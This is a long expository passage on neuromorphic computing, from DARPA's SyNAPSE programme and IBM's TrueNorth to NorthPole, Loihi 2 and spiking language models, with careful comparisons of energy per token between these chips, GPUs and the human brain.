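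HRL Laboratories made a device of its own in the first year. *HRL Researchers to Build Brain-Like Microcircuitry* (2009) reported that the company could pack 10 billion of these artificial synapses into a square centimetre, the same density as in the brain, and that each would survive more than 100 million cycles. Narayan Srinivasa, who led the work, said that a device would last five to seven years at an average of 10 cycles a second. At that rate, a device would go through 100 million cycles in less than four months and 1.6 billion in five years. So either the devices lasted far longer than the stated minimum or Srinivasa assumed that most spikes would leave them unchanged.

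In the next stage, HRL built an array of analogue memristors on top of ordinary transistor circuits. HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA’s SyNAPSE Programs* presents it as the first working array of its kind and sets out a plan to build a complete chip next. HRL's stated goal in 2008 had been 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses. IBM also began with new devices, but the chip that made SyNAPSE famous contains none of them.

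### The cat-scale simulation

While the device work continued, IBM's team wrote a program called C2 that simulated large networks of spiking neurons on supercomputers. It was partly a design tool, because engineers could replace the simulated neurons with models of the circuits they planned to build and see how the whole network behaved.

The team had simulated networks roughly half the size of a mouse's cortex in 2006 and the full size of a rat's in 2007. In November 2009 it announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes two simulations that filled the memory of Dawn, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. Modha's announcement, *ACM Gordon Bell Prize for “The Cat is Out of the Bag”* (2009), gives round figures of a billion neurons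 and 10 trillion synapses, and also mentions a run with 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses, about 4.5% of the size of the human cortex. Modha puts the speed at 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time in one passage and 83 times slower in another.

Each simulated neuron was a single unit that added up its inputs and fired when the total crossed a threshold. The synapses could change strength, and the software wired the neurons together at random, following statistics from studies of the cat's cortex. When the team fed in a pattern in the shape of the IBM logo, activity spread through the network's layers much as experimenters had seen in living brains, but the network was not learning the logo. Modha wrote that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat," openly acknowledging its limits.

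He also forecast that a simulation the size of the human cortex, running in nearly real time, might become possible in 2019. Modha said it would need 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second), and he got the date by extending the trend in supercomputer speeds. The 10¹⁸ figure can be reconstructed from Dawn's speed, which was about 0.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Going from 4.5% of the cortex to all of it takes 22 times as much computing, and running 83 times faster takes another factor of 83, which gives about 0.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

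IBM reached the target size early but not the target speed. In 2012 its team simulated a network with 10¹⁴ synapses on a newer supercomputer, but the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time. No machine reached 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer test until 2022.

### Markram's attack

Five days after the cat announcement, the neuroscientist Henry Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Markram led the Blue Brain Project, which was simulating a small piece of rat brain in much finer detail than IBM's simulation. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the announcement a hoax and a publicity stunt, and said the simulation was nowhere near an ant's brain in complexity.

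Markram's technical complaint was that IBM's simulated neurons were too simple. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) quotes him calling them "point neurons", with no branches, no detailed ion channels and trivially simple synapses. He was right, and neurons without branches cannot do the separate processing that real ones do in their dendrites. Scientific American confirms that IBM's neurons consisted only of a cell body, though it adds that Markram's simulation also ran far slower than real time.

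Markram was also right that we can learn little about what a network can do by counting its neurons and synapses. A cat sees, hunts and remembers because its neurons are connected in particular ways, and a network with random connections has none of those abilities, however large it is. IBM invited the misunderstanding by mentioning a cat in the paper's title.

The charge of fraud is much weaker. Modha had said before the announcement that the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, and IEEE Spectrum reported that he kept correcting journalists who left out the word "scale". His paper won its prize for supercomputing, where getting so many processors to share the work almost evenly was a real achievement.

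It is also unclear whether more detail would have helped. The neuroscientist Jim Olds told IEEE Spectrum that his field lacked a basic theory of cognition, so nobody knew whether a model needed to reproduce the wiring, the ion channels or something smaller. At that time nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Earlier in 2009, Markram had said that researchers could build a human brain within ten years, the same deadline as IBM's forecast, but neither he nor IBM met it.

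### How TrueNorth works

By 2011 IBM had built small test circuits it called neurosynaptic cores. Each core holds a group of neurons and the memory for their synapses, so it never has to fetch connection data from elsewhere. TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in August 2014, puts 4,096 cores on one chip. It has 1 million neurons and 256 million synapses, or 256 neurons per core and 256 synapses per neuron.

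A spike passes through the chip as follows.

- The spike arrives at a core on one of its input lines, which IBM calls axons.
- The core looks up that line in a grid of memory cells, where each cell records whether the line connects to a particular neuron.
- Every connected neuron adds the input to its running total. A neuron whose total crosses a threshold fires a spike and starts again.
- The new spike travels over a network on the chip to an input line on its own core or another one.

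The arrangement saves energy in two ways. Only spikes travel between cores, while the connections stay where they are. A core also does almost nothing until a spike reaches it, because no central clock drives the chip. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) credits these two features for the chip's efficiency.

In other respects TrueNorth is quite conventional. Modha (2014) explains in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* that computers differ from brains in the technology of their parts and in how those parts are arranged, and that IBM chose to work on the arrangement. Samsung made the chip in one of its standard processes, with 5.4 billion ordinary transistors. The chip's synapses are standard memory cells rather than the artificial synapses of the first stage, so they take up more space. It has about 20 transistors per synapse,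 counting those used for everything else, and fits less than a hundredth as many synapses into a square centimetre as HRL's device promised.

The circuits are also digital, whereas Mead wanted to use the physics of each transistor to do arithmetic. IBM gave up the energy saving he hoped for in exchange for a chip that behaves exactly as its designers specify. This let the team write a simulator, called Compass, that reproduced every spike. Programmers developed applications on Compass long before the first chips came back from the factory, and the engineers used it to check the chip's logic. Modha offered a $1,000 bottle of champagne to anyone who found a bug, and nobody won it.

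### How close the chip came to the target

TrueNorth draws about 70 milliwatts and performs 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 picojoules per operation. Olin-Ammentorp gives a range of 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per operation for the brain, so by that measure TrueNorth is about 70 to 700 times less efficient.

The following table compares the chip with DARPA's target. The last two rows are arithmetic from the figures for a single chip.

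| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE target | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | under 1 kW |
| One TrueNorth chip | 10⁶ | 2.56 × 10⁸ | 0.07 W |
| IBM's planned rack of 4,096 chips | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² | about 4 kW |
| 10,000 chips | 10¹⁰ | 2.56 × 10¹² | 0.7 kW |
| About 390,000 chips | 3.9 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ | 27 kW |

Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have enough neurons to meet the target and stay within the one-kilowatt limit. Matching the target's number of synapses would take 39 times as many chips and 27 times the permitted power, because the target assumed 10,000 synapses per neuron, as in the brain, and TrueNorth has 256. The number of synapses is the more important part of the target, since a brain stores what it has learned in its synapses.

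These calculations count only the chips. IBM expected a rack of 4,096 to draw about 4 kilowatts, or nearly one watt per chip, 14 times what the chip itself uses. The rest presumably goes to power supplies, communication and other supporting electronics. At that rate, the 10,000 chips would draw almost 10 kilowatts, and a machine with 10¹⁴ synapses would fill 95 racks and draw about 380 kilowatts. The largest system IBM had built by the announcement had 16 million neurons and 4 billion synapses.

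The energy per operation also depends on how busy the chip is. If the 70 milliwatts and the 46 billion operations per watt come from the same run, the chip was doing 3.2 billion operations a second, or about 12 per synapse each second. An average neuron in the brain fires less than once a second. A chip uses some power even when idle, so at the brain's level of activity TrueNorth would spread that fixed power over fewer operations and use more energy for each.

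TrueNorth was far more energy-efficient than an ordinary computer, though. Modha notes that the 2012 simulation with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 12 gigawatts to run in real time, while the brain uses 20 watts. That simulation modelled the architecture IBM later built as TrueNorth, so we can compare the two directly. TrueNorth chips with a total of 10¹⁴ synapses would draw 27 kilowatts, about 440,000 times less than a supercomputer simulating them.

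Twelve gigawatts is 600 million times the brain's power, within the range of a million to a billion given in DARPA's call. Most of that gap came from making a general-purpose machine imitate spiking neurons one step at a time, and it disappeared when IBM built the neurons directly. Engineers who wanted an ordinary computer to recognise a face had no need to imitate spiking neurons, so the figure is a poor measure of how inefficient ordinary computers are at useful work.

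DARPA made a more modest claim about useful work, that TrueNorth used about 100 times less energy ("two orders of magnitude") than the best traditional systems on pattern-recognition tests. Even this figure is hard to judge, because in its announcement DARPA didn't name those systems or report how accurate they or TrueNorth were.

### What the programme explained about the brain

SyNAPSE produced some neuroscience. IBM's team compiled what it described as the largest map of long-distance connections in the macaque monkey's brain, and used it to plan the connections between the cores. The team also wrote BlueMatter, a program that traces fibre bundles in a living person's brain from magnetic resonance scans. Modha (2013) lists a model of part of the mammalian smell system as well.

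The maps describe where fibres run, but the team had set out to find the brain's core algorithms, on the hypothesis that the cortex repeats one basic circuit. TrueNorth's repeated cores follow that hypothesis but cannot confirm it, because a grid of identical blocks is also the easiest way to design a very large chip and would work just as well if the cortex were organised differently. In 2009 Modha had conceded that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a thinking system, and he announced none in 2014. "We have not built the brain, or any brain here," he wrote.

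The chip gave some support to the usual explanation of why brains need little power. Keeping memory beside the processing and working only when a signal arrives both save energy in silicon, where engineers can measure the effect. Yet TrueNorth, which has both features, still used at least 70 times more energy per operation than the brain. The remaining gap must come from other differences between the chip and the brain, such as the chip's higher voltage and flat layout, or from the way people count the brain's operations.

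### Learning, and LeCun's objection

DARPA had asked for machines that learn from their surroundings without people writing algorithms for them. TrueNorth fell further short of this goal than of any other. One of IBM's test cores in 2011 could learn by itself, using a rule found in brains. The rule strengthens a synapse when its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens it when the spike arrives just after. TrueNorth's cores cannot learn by themselves. At the launch, Modha said only that his team envisioned adding this ability in future.

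So people had to decide what the network would do and load the connections onto the chip. IBM created a programming language for this and a library of more than 150 building blocks called corelets. By 2013 programmers had combined corelets into applications that recognised speakers, read handwritten digits and detected eyes in images, among other things. The largest of these applications had about 10 million synapses, or 4% of what one TrueNorth chip holds. This work was useful, but it was close to the human-written programming that DARPA had wanted to avoid.

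Yann LeCun, who then ran AI research at Facebook and had worked on chips for neural networks himself, criticised the chip as soon as it appeared. He objected to IBM's choice of spiking neurons, arguing that networks of that type had never come near the best accuracy on demanding tasks such as recognising objects in photographs. The best results came from convolutional networks, which he had helped to invent, and their units pass on graded numbers that need about eight bits of precision. A spike is all or nothing, so a spiking neuron has to fire many times to pass on a graded number, and the receiver needs time to average the spikes.

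Sending values as spikes also takes energy. An eight-bit value has 256 possible levels, so a neuron that encodes values by spike count may need up to 255 spikes to send one. At 22 picojoules each, those spikes would use about 5.6 nanojoules at one synapse. More efficient codes need fewer spikes, but the example shows why TrueNorth's energy per synaptic operation can't be compared directly with another chip's energy per multiplication.

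IBM maintained that TrueNorth could run the networks LeCun favoured. Modha had listed convolutional networks among the programs for the architecture in 2013, and at the launch he expected to transfer existing neural-network algorithms to it. In 2016 his team ran convolutional networks on TrueNorth that came close to the best accuracy of the time on several standard tests. The team trained these networks on ordinary processors, using the standard method adjusted to suit the chip's crude synapses, and then copied the connections to TrueNorth.

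That answered LeCun's doubt about accuracy, but only by adopting his kind of network. The chip's power figures, in milliwatts, cover only the running of the trained network and exclude the energy other machines used to train it. IBM later dropped spikes as well, and its 2023 chip NorthPole computes with two-, four- and eight-bit numbers.

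## Which brain features have saved energy in later chips

The chips that followed TrueNorth borrow different features from the brain, so comparing them helps show which features save energy. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside the processing but has no spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker 2, a chip from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, also keep memory close, and their neurons can stay silent when they have nothing to send. So far, nearby memory and low-precision numbers have clearly saved energy. Nobody has yet shown that adding spikes saves more energy when running a language model.

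Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so energy per token is a convenient measure. These chips compete mainly with graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100. GPUs run most AI.

### How NorthPole runs a network

NorthPole has 256 cores in a 16-by-16 grid, each with its own arithmetic circuits and three quarters of a megabyte of memory. A buffer for incoming and outgoing data brings the chip's total memory to 224 megabytes. Engineers load a network's weights into the cores once, before work starts, and the weights stay there. Each core does 2,048 operations per clock cycle on eight-bit numbers and twice as many on four-bit numbers.

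A language model is a stack of layers, and every token passes through all of them in turn. In *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024) ran a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) on 16 cards, each a circuit board with one NorthPole chip. They gave each of the model's 14 main layers its own card and split the output layer between the other two.

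- The server turns the text into numbers and sends them to the first card.
- That card applies its layer, using the weights and the record of earlier tokens that it already holds, and passes a short list of numbers to the next card.
- The last cards produce a new token, which the server feeds back to the first card to begin the next round.

A single request would keep only one layer busy at a time. The team served 28 requests at once, in 14 pairs, so that each layer always had a different pair to work on. The 16 cards generated 28,356 tokens a second while drawing 672 watts, or 0.024 joules per token, and each user received a new token about every millisecond.

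NorthPole takes almost nothing from the brain except the placement of memory. When SyNAPSE began in 2008, Modha aimed to find the brain's algorithm. In *PNAS*, however, he calls NorthPole an AI accelerator and describes his team as "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the architecture's mathematical potential (Modha, 2025).

### How large NorthPole's advantage is

IBM's best-known claim is that NorthPole generates 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100, but this compares NorthPole serving 28 requests at once with an H100 serving one. The H100 used 1.7 joules per token with one request and 0.21 with 16. The most efficient GPU in the test was Nvidia's L4, a small card that draws 72 watts. Serving 64 requests, it used 0.052 joules per token, only 2.2 times as much as NorthPole.

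The gap shrinks because batching spreads the energy of loading the weights over 64 tokens. NorthPole's nearby memory saves much of the same energy, so NorthPole saves less compared with a GPU that has plenty of requests to batch.

The L4 traded speed for efficiency, taking 46 milliseconds to generate each token for a user. That is still about 22 tokens a second, faster than most people read, so someone chatting with the model would hardly notice the delay. It matters more when a program must generate thousands of tokens before it can act.

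Some conditions of the test favoured NorthPole. The chip used four-bit numbers for most of its work, while the GPUs used four-bit weights but 16-bit values passed between layers, because Appuswamy and colleagues knew of no GPU software that could use four bits for both. They also assumed that each GPU draws the same power however many requests it serves, which they acknowledge may understate the GPUs' efficiency.

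The GPUs had the advantage of newer manufacturing processes, which produce transistors that use less energy. NorthPole is made with a 12-nanometre process, several generations older than the L4's 5-nanometre process or the H100's 4-nanometre one. When Modha's team reported NorthPole's first results in *Science* in 2023, it also compared the chip with a GPU made with a similar 12-nanometre process. NorthPole processed 25 times as many images per joule on a standard image-recognition network.

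Appuswamy and colleagues attribute the results mainly to how fast the cores can read their memory, and secondarily to low precision. That is plausible, but they didn't run NorthPole at the GPUs' precision, which would have separated the two effects.

### The price of keeping memory on the chip

At six transistors per bit, storing 224 megabytes takes about half of NorthPole's 22 billion transistors. Large models therefore need a great many chips.

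DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, put 288 cards into a rack of 18 servers that draws about 30 kilowatts. The rack can hold 18 copies of the 3-billion-parameter model but only three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, because each of those needs 84 cards. By their calculation, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b would need 440 cards in 28 servers. Going by the power they measured for the smaller model, those servers would draw about 50 kilowatts. At four bits each, the model's 120 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes, which fits into the 80 gigabytes of memory attached to a single H100. One H100 would serve far fewer tokens a second than 440 cards, but an operator with few users could run the model on it.

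Energy per token also rises steeply with the size of the model. The 84 cards and their servers drew 10 kilowatts while running the 8-billion-parameter model, and generated about 9,550 tokens a second if we include the time spent reading prompts. That is 1.05 joules per token, 44 times the figure for the 3-billion-parameter model. Three things multiply together to produce this increase:

- The larger model needs 5.25 times as many cards.
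- It generates only a third as many tokens a second.
- The measured power includes the servers, which makes it 2.8 times higher per card. The 672 watts for the smaller model covered only the cards.

The drop in speed also comes from limited memory. Besides the weights, the cards must store a record of every conversation in progress, and they can hold only 28 conversations of about 2,000 tokens. The model's layers form a chain of 81 stages. Each conversation can occupy only one stage at a time while the model generates text, so at most about a third of the stages are working, and the others draw power while idle. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations, only 14 fitted and the output roughly halved.

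Idle brain tissue needs energy, as idle chips do. NorthPole's designers recommend their system mainly for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need fewer chips and make it easier to keep them busy.

### How the spiking chips run a network

*Event-Based Vision at the Edge* describes the first SpiNNaker chip, which had 18 small general-purpose processors. Each ran a program that simulated a group of neurons, and a router on the chip copied every spike to all its destinations. Researchers could try a new neuron model by rewriting the program, but each update took a series of instructions, which uses more energy than a circuit built for the purpose. The designers of SpiNNaker 2 intended it as an alternative to GPUs and added circuits for the multiplications that ordinary neural networks need.

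Loihi 2 also lets programmers define how a neuron behaves, but its cores specialise in this work. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the chip as follows.

- A message reaches one of the chip's 120 cores, which stores the weights of the connections to its own neurons, usually at eight bits each.
- Each receiving neuron runs a short program that combines the input with the neuron's stored state. One core can simulate up to 8,192 neurons.
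- If the result isn't zero, the neuron sends a message to other neurons. If it is zero, nothing travels.
- The cores work without a common clock but wait for one another at the end of every time step.

Loihi 2's neurons can send each other numbers of up to 32 bits. This avoids LeCun's objection to TrueNorth's all-or-nothing spikes, and it also makes the chip less like a brain. The neurons still save energy by staying silent, but they don't have to encode a value as a series of spikes.

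Intel's largest Loihi 2 machine, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips that together hold up to 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. DARPA's SyNAPSE program aimed for ten times as many neurons and nearly 800 times as many synapses.

An earlier survey of results from the first Loihi chip, *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (2021) by Davies and colleagues at Intel, found that ordinary deep networks, in which signals run only from input to output, gained little if anything from the chip. Networks that relied on feedback, precise spike timing or sparse activity sometimes used orders of magnitude less energy and time than conventional methods. So it made sense to look for a language model with more feedback.

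### A language model on Loihi 2

Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters that suits the chip. Nearly all its weights are in effect minus one, zero or one, so the chip can add, subtract or skip instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. Skipping them saves energy but not memory, because listing the positions of the non-zero weights would take about 7.5 times as much space as storing every weight, including the zeros.

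The model also keeps a running summary of the text, which each neuron updates from its own stored state. Transformers, the usual design for language models, refer back to every earlier token, so each new token takes more work as the text grows. The model's energy use per token on Loihi 2 stays the same however long the text is.

The team estimates, based on a preliminary version of the software, that Loihi 2 uses 0.405 joules to generate a token and 0.0037 joules to read one. Reading takes less energy because the whole prompt is available in advance, so the model can take in a new token at every time step, which keeps all the layers busy. When it generates text, it can't start on the next token until the last one has come out, so only one layer is active at a time.

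Multiplying energy per token by tokens per second gives a power of about 17 watts for generating 41.5 tokens a second and about 25 watts for reading 6,632 tokens a second. The chips handled 160 times as many tokens a second for only about 50% more power. If the estimates are right, most of the power goes to keeping the hardware on, and inactivity saves little of it. NorthPole reduces this waste by filling the idle layers with other users' requests, which the Loihi test did not do.

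The team also ran two transformers on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU computer for robots and other devices. The 400-million-parameter model used at least 0.72 joules per generated token and the 500-million-parameter model at least 0.79, about twice the Loihi figure. But the Jetson ran them with 16-bit numbers. A GPU serving one request at a time spends much of its energy loading weights, so four-bit weights could plausibly cut its energy use by half or more and eliminate Loihi's advantage.

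The larger of the two transformers, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, is also much more accurate than the model on Loihi 2. It averages 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests, while the Loihi 2 model averages 39.6% and guessing would score about 33%. Abreu and colleagues expect that Qwen's training method would bring their model close to Qwen's accuracy, but they have not tried it.

They also report that an H100 running the same model used 10 joules per generated token, 24 times as much as Loihi 2. But the H100 was generating only about 13 tokens a second. In IBM's tests, an H100 serving one request generated 406 tokens a second with a model eight times as large, so the software in the Loihi comparison left most of the GPU unused. Reading a 16,000-token prompt kept the H100 busy, and it used 0.0009 joules per token, a quarter of what Loihi 2 used to read the same text.

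### Spikes on a programmable chip

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic spike-based large language model*, tested spikes more directly by converting an ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters into a spiking one. They ran it on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and claim a 19.8-fold improvement in energy efficiency over Nvidia's A800 GPU.

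During training, each neuron in the model puts out a small whole number. When the model runs, the neuron sends that number as a series of spikes spread over several time steps. A four-bit number can be as high as 15, so it needs 15 steps. The receiving neuron adds the connection's weight once for each spike instead of multiplying. The model used 946 mebibytes of memory, far more than fits on the FPGA, so most of its weights had to come from separate memory. The experiment therefore tests spikes and short numbers with little benefit from nearby memory.

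The headline figure of 19.8 is a ratio of dynamic power only, the part of a chip's power that depends on its activity. Energy per token, which is total power divided by speed, is more informative. The FPGA drew 27.35 watts and generated 161.8 tokens a second, or 0.17 joules per token. The A800 drew 328.6 watts and generated 74.7 tokens a second, or 4.4 joules per token. By this measure the FPGA was 26 times more efficient.

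But the A800 was running an uncompressed model, one request at a time. The model took up 20 gigabytes, although 1.5 billion weights need only 6 gigabytes even at 32 bits each. IBM's tests included the A100, which is nearly the same processor with faster links to other GPUs. The A100 used 1.4 joules per token when serving one request with a compressed model twice as large. Halving this to allow for the model's size gives 0.7 joules, about four times the FPGA's figure. With 64 requests at once, the A100 used only 0.13 joules per token, less than the FPGA even with the larger model. Most of the 26-fold advantage came from comparing the FPGA with a GPU running an uncompressed model, and batching would remove the rest.

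The conversion also made the model less accurate. The original averaged 45.3% on six tests and the spiking version 41.1%. The version with the sparsest spikes, the type the team ran on the FPGA, averaged 39.0%. An ordinary model from the same family with only 169 million parameters averaged 39.6%, so anyone who could accept the sparse model's accuracy could instead use an ordinary model about a ninth of its size. Larger spiking models lost less. At 7 billion parameters, the average fell from 70.4% to 66.4% on a somewhat different set of tests, but Xu and colleagues report no FPGA measurement for that model.

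Their count of operations shows where the claimed savings come from. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model does 1,445 billion operations on the test input, and they list 629 billion for the spiking version and 105 billion for the sparse one. In the spiking version, a neuron fires in 30% of about 23 time steps, or seven times for each number it sends. That should require seven times as many operations as the original, roughly 10,000 billion. Dividing this by 16 gives exactly the published figure, and the same calculation reproduces the sparse version's figure. They evidently counted each addition as a sixteenth of an operation because the numbers being added are so short.

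Counting each of the spiking model's operations as less than a full one is reasonable, since adding a four-bit number takes much less energy than multiplying two 32-bit ones. But the same should apply to an ordinary network that uses short numbers. The published figures for SpikeLLM, a rival model with four-bit weights and values, imply counting each operation as one eighth of a full one. On that basis, compressing the original model to four bits would reduce its total to about 180 billion operations, less than a third of the spiking version's. Only the sparse version would use fewer, and it had lost half of the original's lead over guessing. Low precision accounts for most of the reduction, and spikes help only when they are very rare.

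### Joules per token

The following table gives the energy per generated token in these tests, calculated from the published power and speed.

| Hardware | Parameters | Requests at once | Joules per token | Power counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 3 billion | 28 | 0.024 | Cards |
| L4 GPU | 3 billion | 64 | 0.052 | Card |
| L4 GPU | 3 billion | 1 | 0.67 | Card |
| H100 GPU | 3 billion | 16 | 0.21 | Card |
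| H100 GPU | 3 billion | 1 | 1.7 | Card |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | 8 billion | 28 | 1.05 | Cards and servers |
| FPGA with spiking model | 1.5 billion | 1 | 0.17 | Chip |
| A800 GPU | 1.5 billion | 1 | 4.4 | GPU |
| Loihi 2 (estimate) | 370 million | 1 | 0.41 | Loihi 2 system |
| Jetson GPU | 400 million | 1 | 0.72 | Processors and input/output |

Ranking the chips by these numbers would be a mistake. On the L4, going from one request to 64 changes the result by a factor of 13, more than most of the differences between chips. Including the servers also raises the energy per token. Modha's *About Me* reports 500,000 tokens a second on 30 kilowatts for a full rack running the 3-billion-parameter model, or 0.06 joules per token, two and a half times the figure for the cards alone. The models also differ in accuracy, and a token from a less accurate model is less useful.

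None of the figures include training, which still takes place on GPUs. IBM trained the 3-billion-parameter model at full precision on a trillion tokens before compressing it. Storing the 8-billion-parameter model's numbers in fewer bits made it less accurate, so DeBole and colleagues trained it further on eight H100s for up to two weeks. Its average score over 19 tests then matched the original's. Xu and colleagues also trained their spiking model on GPUs.

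### The dispute over benchmarks

A convincing test of whether spikes save energy would run the same model on the same chip with spikes and with ordinary short numbers, at the same accuracy. Each of these experiments instead changed the chip and at least one other thing, such as the model, its precision or the number of requests.

Mike Davies, who led Intel's work on Loihi, called for shared benchmarks in 2019, and researchers from universities and companies have since developed one called NeuroBench. One part of it counts a network's operations regardless of the hardware, listing multiplications and plain additions separately. It would include all 10,000 billion of the spiking model's additions, and readers could decide how much weight to give each one. The other part measures the speed and energy use of complete systems on agreed tasks.

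NeuroBench's first tasks include recognising spoken words, detecting objects in video from event cameras and predicting a monkey's movements from its brain signals. These are jobs for small devices that receive a steady stream of data, where chips that work only when a signal arrives have the best chance of saving energy. None of the tasks involves a language model, so claims about language models still rest on tests by the teams that built the systems.

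Kudithipudi and colleagues defend the field in *Neuromorphic Computing at Scale*, a 2025 review in *Nature*. They don't expect a single design to suit every use, and they argue that the technology needs larger systems and better programming tools. They also see sparsity as one of the most valuable lessons from the brain, which forms many connections as it grows and then removes most of them. Their point about tools is fair, since GPUs benefit from years of software work, while the Loihi 2 results came from preliminary code. Better software could well improve those results, but it would have to cut the energy per token by more than half to stay ahead of a GPU running a compressed model.

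### Commercial use by late 2026

Neuromorphic chips have buyers and users, but there is little sign that they are replacing GPUs. The Dresden company SpiNNcloud sells machines that use SpiNNaker 2. In November 2025, DeBole and colleagues still called NorthPole a research prototype, although they had connected it to IBM's cloud service. Modha says NorthPole has more than 100 users.

TokenRing's *The Brain-Inspired Revolution* (2026), a syndicated article from January, reported that Intel had released a Loihi 3 chip commercially and that NorthPole was moving into full-scale production. It cited no source for either claim, and Modha's later accounts of NorthPole don't mention full-scale production. Researchers were still working with Loihi 2 that month, when *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2* (2026) appeared. TokenRing's article deserves little weight unless Intel or IBM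 confirms its claims.

Modha left IBM in July 2026, after leading its brain-inspired computing project for 22 years. In *The Long Arc*, Modha (2026) says the project has received more than $225 million from the US military since 2008. In August he founded a company and announced it with "Nothing to see here", so outsiders can't tell whether it will build chips like NorthPole.

Shortly before he left, Modha linked to news that MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US military research centre, had been testing IBM's AI processor in flight. An aircraft has limited power and cooling, and it must respond to its own sensors at once instead of waiting to collect requests from many users. So a GPU can process only small batches, the condition in which IBM's tests found the largest advantage for NorthPole.

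## Whether the brain still uses less energy than AI for the same work

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy that machines and people use for the same language work and finds that machines already use less. Comparisons between chips leave out people, who were the original point of comparison.

He based the human figure on conversation, in which people speak at a median of about 200 words a minute and most speak at between 100 and 300. A 20-watt brain uses 1,200 joules a minute, so each word takes 6 joules at the median rate, 12 at 100 words a minute and 4 at 300. For the machines, he used data from ML.ENERGY, a University of Michigan benchmark that measures the energy GPUs use per token. He took 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 or its successor, the B200, and doubled their energy per token, assuming that a word averages two tokens. The models used clearly less energy per word than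 people, and a statistical test showed that a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

Assuming two tokens per word favors the brain. English text usually takes about four tokens for every three words, and using that ratio would cut the machines' energy figures by a third.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives newer measurements from the ML.ENERGY team. It reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion weights, uses 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation on one B200. At two tokens a word, that is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of what a speaker's brain uses.

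### Why the result depends on batching

Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as m + k/b, where b is the number of requests the processor serves at once. All requests in a batch share the energy k needed to load the weights for one step, and each request needs additional energy m for its own arithmetic. As the batch grows, each token's share of the loading energy shrinks, but the total energy per token never falls below m.

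The Qwen measurements allow a rough estimate of both constants. The model used 0.209 joules per token with 128 simultaneous requests and 0.151 with 512, which gives about 9.9 joules for k and 0.13 for m. Serving a single user would then take 10 joules per token, or 20 per word, more than three times what the speaker's brain uses. With four users, the machine would use slightly less energy per word than the brain. This extrapolation is uncertain because it is based on only two measurements. The true figure for one user is probably somewhat lower, since a GPU draws less power when it has few requests.

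Olin-Ammentorp says that AI can match the brain's energy per token only with batching, where several users' requests share each loading of the model's weights. That seems right for large models but too strong for small ones, which have fewer weights to load. A contributor to Communications of the ACM had a model with 8 billion weights write a 250-word essay on an Apple laptop chip. It took 20 seconds and less than 200 joules, or under 0.8 joules a word, without batching.

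Waiting times and memory limit how large a batch can be. When Chung and colleagues ran the large Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on eight B200s, its energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in memory.

### One user and a very large store

The brain's energy use can't be divided among many users, but the brain may store far more information than any single processor. Olin-Ammentorp estimates its capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes by multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 4.7 bits per synapse.

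A machine that had to read that much for every token would need batching to come anywhere near the brain's efficiency. Even the lower figure would fill the memory of about 740 H100s. Each can read its 80 gigabytes in 24 milliseconds, so reading all of it once at full power would use about 12,500 joules. More than 4,000 requests would have to share each reading to bring the energy down to 3 joules per token, the equivalent of a speaker's 6 joules per word.

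The estimate is of how much synapses could store, and nobody knows how much of that capacity holds distinct information. The brain could also store more than the estimate, which covers only the strength of each synapse and omits other properties that may carry information, such as how likely the synapse is to release transmitter. A machine may need much less storage than the brain. Qwen 3 32B can converse fluently and takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, about a thousandth of the lower estimate.

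### Whether a spoken word is a fair unit

Olin-Ammentorp concedes that counting words assumes thought depends on language. He defends the measure by citing research that found people put out about ten bits of information a second when they speak, about the same rate as when they solve a Rubik's cube or play a video game.

This answers only part of the objection, because the rate of output is a poor measure of how much thinking went into it. A chess player may think for twenty minutes before making one move. Measuring energy per word would also make the brain look worse on hard work. A person who takes an hour to write 250 words uses 288 joules of brain energy per word, 48 times as much as in conversation. Language models also do work that never appears in the answer, so energy per finished task is a better measure for both.

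### Counting the whole brain and the whole machine

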